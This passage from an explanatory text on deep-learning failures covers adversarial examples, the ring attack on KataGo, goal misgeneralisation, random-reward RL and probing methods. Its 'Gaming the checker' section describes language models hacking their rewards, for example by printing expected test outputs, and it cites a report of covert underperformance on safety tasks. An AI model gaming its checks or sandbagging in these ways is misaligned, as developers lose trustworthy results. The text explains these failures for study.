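The same thing happened with a medical network designed for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. For two versions, the researchers also compared the predicted probabilities with how often patients had the disease. The results for these two versions were similar on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new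 camera type, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Underspecification and shortcuts that raise the test score need different remedies. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer network that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, and they may have used information that wasn't in the picture, so a network that ignored the ink could have scored lower. Developers have to change the data to fix such a shortcut. With underspecification, where several networks score equally well, they can instead run extra tests that imitate the conditions of use and keep a network that passes, perhaps without losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

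### Changes too small to see

Pixelation and new cameras are accidents. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a network answer wrongly, often so slightly that people can't see the difference. (Go programs have a related weakness, to opponents trained to exploit them.)

One explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a linear model takes the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each by either 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314. If the attacker moves each number up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by about 0.02. But if the attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, the total changes by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96.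 With weights of the same size, the total for an image of 150,528 numbers could change by about 47.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their input because they behave too much like linear models. Its method uses backpropagation to find which direction of change in each number in the image raises the loss, then moves every number one small step in that direction. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

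The attack works, but the explanation for it is incomplete. Networks built from the simple neurons described earlier are linear within patches of their input space, and under this explanation an image and its altered copy should lie in the same patch. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different patches, and that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

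### Bugs or features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks work by changing patterns that help classify ordinary photographs but are too faint for people to notice. They slightly altered the CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network would misclassify them, then labelled each image with that wrong class. In one version of the experiment, every image in a class got the same new label. All the dogs might be labelled "cat", for example, while still looking like dogs, so a person would see every label in this training set as wrong.

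A new network trained on these images was right on 43.7% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible animals would have taught it to call dogs cats, so it must have learned from the faint alterations, and the same faint patterns must also occur in normal photographs of cats. In another version of the experiment, which assigned the wrong labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%.

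This would also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since both have probably learned the same faint patterns. On this account, the problem also comes partly from the goal of training, because a network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies, Goh (2019) showed that when the labels are random, the alterations also carry weak traces of visible features. These traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the dogs-to-cats version, whose visible features point to the wrong class, to rule out this explanation.

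In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed attacks that fool a single network without using patterns it shares with other networks. Each attack was designed to change an image so that the target network misclassified it while ten others still classified it correctly. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard attacks fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Networks trained on the resulting images learned almost nothing about normal photographs.

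Nakkiran also showed that fitting mislabelled examples can make a network easy to fool, even when it does not harm ordinary accuracy. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, which is possible even if an attacker changes each pixel a great deal. When 10% of the training labels were wrong and a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of all the labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data resisted attack.

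Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. The two sides ended up close to agreement. Some adversarial examples come from useful patterns and some from accidental flaws in the network. Standard attacks rely heavily on the useful patterns, so removing every accidental flaw would not be enough to make a network robust.

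*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a more recent, geometric explanation. It examines the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Small colour images can vary in 3,072 directions. By one measure, the images an ordinary network classes as "cat" vary in about 3,060 of them, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. Most of the images the network is confident about look like noise to people. Because the set extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost any picture, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network label it "cat". Across 18 networks, those whose classes varied in fewer directions were harder to fool. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show how to train a network whose classes are as narrow as people's.

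### How robust are networks now?

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 such networks published up to 2024. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly labelled 93.6% of ordinary test images and 75.28% after a standard set of attacks that could change each number in an image by up to 8/255. Salvatore and colleagues tested an undefended network that scored 94.78% on ordinary images and 0% under attack.

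Where Bunzel could compare networks of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and type of attack. The 75.28% figure may also be too high, since an attack that nobody has tried yet might succeed more often.

More computing power alone won't close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under attack by training on 300 million artificial images. They predicted from the trend across many networks that this accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors. In a small test, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right. The attack had changed roughly one image in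 ten so much that its original label no longer fitted. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target, but the best networks still score well below people.

Language models that accept pictures inherit the problem from their image encoder, the network that converts a picture into a form the language model can use. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that encoders adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and text gave better protection than earlier robust encoders.

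### Moving a medical network

A hospital's scanners and patients change, whereas an attacker who adjusts individual pixels is rarely a concern. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays to recognise 14 conditions, then tested them on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. These were research models, so the results don't give the error rates of commercial products.

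The networks still ranked patients well. The better network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the conditions shared with Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with Hanoi, perhaps because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there. But a hospital also needs a threshold, the score above which the software flags a patient, and the thresholds chosen at NIH failed badly. The same network flagged 42.4% of the patients with fluid in the lungs (edema) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, or about one of 121 patients.

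A network can rank patients well even when its threshold is useless. Suppose sick patients score 0.6, healthy ones score 0.3 and the software flags anyone above 0.5. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.2, the sick still score higher than the healthy and the AUC doesn't change, but the software no longer flags anyone. The share of cases caught could also rise at a new hospital, as well as fall. The other network caught 70% of cases of collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) at Stanford, up from 49.5% at NIH.

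Heat maps barely helped to spot the mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether a network was more often wrong when its heat map pointed away from the chest. Adding this information to the network's confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUC. DeGrave and colleagues got useful hints from heat maps, but they were looking for a cue that affected many images, and they confirmed it by editing the images.

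A network can also lose accuracy within a single institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 network with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, collected over a longer, partly overlapping period.

The benefit of more data depends on what the data add. In *nnFoundation* (2026), outside partners, including companies, tried large pretrained networks for three-dimensional scans on their own tasks. Pretraining helped when the partners had few training examples, although they weren't testing for shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that extra data does not necessarily remove shortcuts, but that more accurately labelled and less biased data can reduce them. In the pneumonia experiment, for example, another 100,000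 X-rays from the same two hospitals would have repeated the link between hospital and disease, whereas a set of only 20,000 patients with equal disease rates at both hospitals removed it.

Care in collecting the images also seems to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them only in the collection that computer scientists had assembled, not in the three that medical professionals had curated.

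If developers can't collect better data, they can try to make a network ignore a shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the patient, and got better results at outside hospitals. The method requires developers to know the shortcut in advance. It can also remove real information, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out, because a scanner or a hospital department may be associated with how ill its patients are.

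## What goes wrong in deep reinforcement learning?

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data by acting, so an early mistake can keep it away from the experience that would correct it. By contrast, a network that learns to read X-rays has a fixed training set, and its mistakes don't affect which X-rays come next. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1, and another pays 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. An agent tries each machine once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average so far. Four times out of five, the better machine pays nothing on its first try and the agent never plays it again. Occasional random moves solve this problem, but in a long game like Montezuma's Revenge they rarely produce the sequence of moves that earns a reward.

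The training targets also change as the network learns, because Q-learning computes them partly from the network's own estimates. The results can be sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) found that some of their agents failed to learn when that number was below 0.01.

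For years, most deep reinforcement learning researchers had no separate test set. DeepMind trained and tested each Atari agent on the same game, so a high score could come partly from memorised routines.

### Same program, different luck

Henderson and colleagues used a standard algorithm called TRPO to train a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, to run. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. A standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence that one method was better than the other, even though both groups had used the same method. By contrast, the 50 image networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different seeds scored almost the same on the ordinary test.

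Scores also depended on the code. Henderson and colleagues compared three published implementations of the algorithm TRPO, using the same settings and five random seeds for each. The implementations averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, but the one that scored 205 had the highest score of the three on Hopper, a one-legged robot. With another algorithm, PPO, changing the size of the policy network lowered the HalfCheetah score from 2,201 to −1,180.

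*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson's review, including Henderson's own, used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers reported only their best runs.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much results depend on the number of training runs. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games, and for which most published results came from three or five runs. They ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a laboratory with fewer runs might have reported. The median score across games, the usual summary, varied so much that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs. The algorithm DER may well be better than a rival that had beaten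 it in the published results.

Differences in scoring made the comparisons even less reliable. Some researchers reported an agent's best score during training, while others reported its score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the more generous method used for an algorithm called CURL, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result.

More runs would help, but five runs on each of the 50 or so games in the full Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 days of processor time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of uncertainty and the average of the middle half of all scores, which needs fewer runs than the median to give a stable figure. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence".

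These problems cast doubt on claims that one training method is better than another, but much less on AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish. A program that wins so clearly is strong, even if training with another random seed would have produced a weaker one.

### Learning the levels instead of the game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a video game called CoinRun to give agents a proper test set. The agent's character starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right, which it must do without touching obstacles or enemies. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could make as many as they liked and keep some for testing. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents completed after 256 million training steps. The small network has the same three convolutional layers as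 DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, and the other is deeper.

| Number of training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

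When trained on 100 levels, both agents scored nearly perfectly on those levels but failed about a third of the new ones. This is overfitting in the strict sense, because the new levels came from the same generator. Researchers customarily tested agents only on their training levels. Anyone who did so here would have seen nothing wrong, and would even have preferred the small network trained on 100 levels to the one trained on 16,000.

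The larger, deeper network again did better on new examples, and needed far fewer training levels to generalise well. Dropout, weight decay and altered images also helped, but making some of the agent's actions random during training helped more. The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes.

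### The right skill and the wrong goal

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

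*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, more than enough to prevent the overfitting that Cobbe and colleagues found. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. A coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, and the trained agent may have picked up a few more because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

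Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent gets little reward in a changed environment because it skilfully does something else, as if maximising a different reward. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that it wants anything.

They also proposed a way to distinguish this from plain incompetence, and tried it in a small grid world. They calculated how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for a particular square, and how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. One agent went efficiently to where the goal had been during training, and its path was about 8 million times as probable under the first assumption as under the second. Another had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from a new place. The method gave only a 7% probability that this agent was heading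 for a particular square. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in bigger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to judge by watching the agents.

In another experiment, the reward was a yellow diagonal line somewhere in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the trained agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had never separated colour from shape, so the agent's choice depended on its inductive bias. In a third game, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

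Different parts of one agent can even learn different substitutes for the reward. The CoinRun agent had a policy, which chose its moves, and a separate estimate of each state's value, which guided training. The estimate was highest when the agent stood beside the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it on all 114 occasions. It should have stopped there if the policy had learned to aim for the wall.

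In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level. In mazes, however, agents kept heading for the usual corner unless the reward had appeared over quite a large area in training. In both cases, as with medical shortcuts, designers have to know which coincidence to remove from training.

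### A badly chosen reward

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded nothing else. In other cases, the reward is wrong. The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to win races, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it still scored more points than it could have by completing the course.

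Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by whether the agent still scores well when it behaves badly. The boat behaved badly but scored highly, whereas the CoinRun agent's score fell when the coin moved. More varied racecourses would not have fixed the boat, because circling was the best way to earn the reward, and changing the reward would not have fixed the CoinRun agent.

A wrong reward is easy to miss when looking only at scores. In an example from Henderson and colleagues, a simulated swimming robot can score about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve rises as it would if the robot were learning to swim, so they recommend publishing videos of the behaviour along with the scores.

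### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and is much stronger than any human. Because its training opponent was as strong as it was and playing to win, one might expect training to have removed its weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training another program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights.

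The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, then passed as well and won on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, and trained a new adversary.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. A search that long takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

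The adversary is weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it, whereas KataGo beats professionals. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and nearly all of that went into finding a single blind spot in KataGo.

People can use the same attack because it is a general plan, not an exact sequence of moves. To fool an image classifier, an attacker has to adjust thousands of numbers by amounts that only a computer could work out. In the ring attack, a player only has to recognise a shape and surround it while KataGo plays elsewhere. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and a co-author of the paper, learned the attack from records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which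 a professional would almost never lose.

Even the best player in the world needs a head start to beat KataGo in normal play. The top-ranked Shin Jin-seo beat it 2–1 in July 2026 (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026). He had a two-stone advantage and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

### Have the defences worked?

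KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had trained for longer, along with two others. One alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds, so that KataGo trained against each new attack. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. KataGo's main developer had suggested that convolutional networks assess whether a group is safe using a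 local rule that fails for large rings. The table shows how often the attacks still won.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result counts against the local-rule explanation, because the new program lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it and can barely play Go. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent that plays only against itself may never build and attack such rings, so training may not correct how it judges them.

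The practice defences lowered the attackers' success rate and made attacks take more computing power. A new attack on the nine-round version won 81% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against one known attack also took little computing power. But each defence worked mainly against the attacks KataGo had practised against. A person sees a ring with a slightly different group inside it as the same problem, and a beginner can learn the answer in a few minutes, but the networks seem to have learned each variant more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

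Training against a much larger collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026. Transformers play better, but the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that the new design alone will remove the weakness.

### Why did random rewards improve mathematics scores?

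Developers who use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's mathematics typically have a program reward solutions with the right final answer. In 2025, researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, random rewards instead. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such experiments, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

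A random reward contains no information about which solutions are right, so something else must explain the improvement. One possible explanation is clipping, a feature of the training method that limits how far an update can change the probability of a token. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. A token with a probability of 10% then has limits of 8% and 12%, and either can restrict an update. A token with a probability of 90% has limits of 72% and 108%, and only the lower one can restrict an update because no probability can exceed 100%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down about equally, but clipping restricts more of the downward pushes on tokens that were already likely, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which may have helped it solve the problems.

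Another explanation is contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. Qwen could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards might have made it easier for Qwen to recall memorised answers. Consistent with this, the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse.

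Neither explanation is generally accepted. A third group calculated that the clipping effect is too small to matter, found gains in some models other than Qwen, and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes further experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. The researchers who ran those experiments attributed the original gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. The studies are hard to compare because they used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

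The experiments are also relevant to a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or draws out those it already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can draw out dormant ability, because if a model already produces useful reasoning in response to a prompt, some random updates will happen to reinforce it. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on meaningless strings of tokens instead of real problems. The effect of the training depended on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

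This is a reasonable account of the random-reward gains, since the model can't have learned any mathematics from random rewards. But reinforcement learning can create ability if the reward is accurate and the agent gets enough practice, as it did in AlphaZero, which learned without human games. It's harder to say how much it adds to a language model already trained on a vast amount of mathematics, and a rising score on an old benchmark isn't enough to tell.

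### Gaming the checker

Like the boat, a language model can earn reward in ways its developers didn't intend. A model asked to write a program might recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking.

Whether a model learns to exploit a checker's mistakes depends partly on what kind of mistakes they are. If a checker accepts all correct answers and a random 10% of wrong ones, correct answers still earn ten times as much reward on average, so training still favours them. But if the checker accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, the phrase earns full reward every time and is much easier to produce than a proof.

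A model must come across a flaw in its checker before training can reinforce exploiting it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models too weak to produce the output that triggers a flaw can't exploit it, so a checker that worked well for one model may fail for a more capable one. Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size. Reward hacking also depends on how long training lasts, how tightly it keeps the model to its earlier behaviour, and how easily the model can earn reward by doing the task as intended. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lists of apparent hidden grading rules could be another sign of reward hacking if its training included similar graders, but leaked tasks might also explain them.

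Developers can sometimes see a behaviour emerge in training without knowing what caused it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that an unwanted behaviour in one of its models had grown during reinforcement learning, and that the company had not found the exact cause.

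## How do researchers test what a network has learned?

Two networks can get the same test score by following different rules, so researchers have to experiment on a network to find out which rule it follows. Some experiments use only its inputs and outputs. Others examine its internal activity, meaning the numbers its neurons output for a particular input, or change that activity to see what happens.

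### Changing the input

In a behavioural test, researchers pick a property that might matter, make inputs that differ in that property and as little else as possible, and compare the network's outputs. Pomerleau found out about the grass in roughly this way, and DeGrave and colleagues used the same approach when they edited X-rays.

If changing one property of the input consistently changes the output, that property affects the network's answers on similar inputs. This test works even on a commercial model whose weights are secret. But it doesn't show how the network uses the property, and researchers can only test for properties they have thought of. It is also hard to change just one property, since painting out the grass in a photograph, for example, also changes the photograph's overall colour.

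*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a chess network with 270 million parameters that picks its moves without any search. It has an Elo rating of 2750, which only the world's best players reach. In Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, its play drops closer to amateur level. The pieces move the same way in both games, so much of the network's skill must depend on the kinds of position that ordinary chess produces. The drop doesn't show whether the network had memorised openings or learned patterns that only work with the usual arrangement.

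### Heat maps

Attribution methods give each part of an input a number for its influence on one output. For an image, researchers usually display the numbers as a heat map. The simplest method uses backpropagation to calculate how sensitive the score for a label such as "dog" is to a small change in each pixel. Grad-CAM does a similar calculation for the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map of influential regions.

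Some methods also multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. If a model computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradients are 3 and −2 for every input, and for the input (1, 0) the products are 3 and 0. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so the products there are zero. A map of the products will have the shape of the digit whatever the weights are, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network had learned to rely on the digit.

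Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this problem by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, working from the last layer to the first, and recalculating the heat maps as they went. A map that stays the same can't be explaining anything the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Two other methods gave mixed results. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, these methods' maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the numbers, which distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, were scrambled.

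In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. The researchers also ran the photographs through an edge detector, a simple program with no network or training. Its pictures looked very similar to the maps from the methods that had failed.

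*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites a 2021 result that the outcome also depends on the data. The checks alone therefore can't settle which method is best.

A more direct test is to hide parts of the image and see whether the network's confidence falls as the map predicts. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two methods in this way on photographs of hand signs. Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and a little beyond it, while a variant called Grad-CAM++ produced neat maps that closely followed the fingers. But when the researchers kept only the region that Grad-CAM++ had highlighted, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97.4%. It had been using the rest of the hand, so the sharper maps were the less accurate ones.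 (Some of the fall may have another cause, since a mostly hidden photograph is unlike anything in the training set.)

A heat map can also highlight the right region by luck. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution methods may highlight whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative. Brain lesions often stand out in scans, so a map that highlights a lesion doesn't prove that the method can find what the network used. The paper recommends rechecking earlier successes for this reason. Heat maps are safer as a source of hypotheses to test by other means, such as editing the image.

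### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's internal activity. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, researchers run sentences through it and record the activity at one layer for each word. They train the probe to predict from this activity whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on, without changing the model. Then they test the probe on new sentences. If it does well, the activity contains information about parts of speech in a form that this type of probe can extract.

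A probe's accuracy can be misleading because the probe also learns. A large enough probe could learn to recognise cats from the raw pixels of photographs, with no help from the network under study. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech used in the real task, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these invented tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the invented one.

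The table shows their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons could learn nearly any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind did slightly better on the invented version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

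Measuring selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about where a model represents something. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, where it scored 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and for most words that is enough to guess the part of speech.

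Control tasks also have a weakness, because a high score on one may come partly from the language model. Each word's invented tag depends only on the word's identity, which the model represents. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

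A control also has to account for the particular shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into other runs, and trained probes to predict which copies would recover the answer. Copies from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same point in the reasoning and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

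### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good subject for probing because it was not trained on human games, so it can't have learned human ideas by imitation. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained it for a million steps and saved copies of the network during training. They collected concepts that a program can calculate for any position, such as whether a player is in check, could capture the opponent's queen or has a safe king. Many came from the hand-written rules of Stockfish, the chess program AlphaZero had beaten. They then trained a separate linear probe for each combination of concept, layer and saved copy, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested each probe on other positions.

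For comparison, they also trained probes on the board position itself, on a network with random weights, and on random targets. A network can only make the information about the board already in its input easier to extract, and the comparisons show how much of that improvement was due to training.

For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 steps, or 3% of the way through training, and then improved quickly. Accuracy typically rose over the first ten or so of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. One concept was whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move. Recognising this threat takes a little looking ahead, so the network seems to work out some consequences of possible moves even without its search.

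AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. It gave all opening moves similar probabilities for the first 25,000 steps, then adopted standard openings over the next 35,000 or so. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between the saved copies before seeing the other results. He judged that the network's estimates of the pieces' worth were crude at 16,000 steps but solid at 32,000, and that later copies were better mainly at evaluating attacks on the king. The 32,000-step copy won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step copy.

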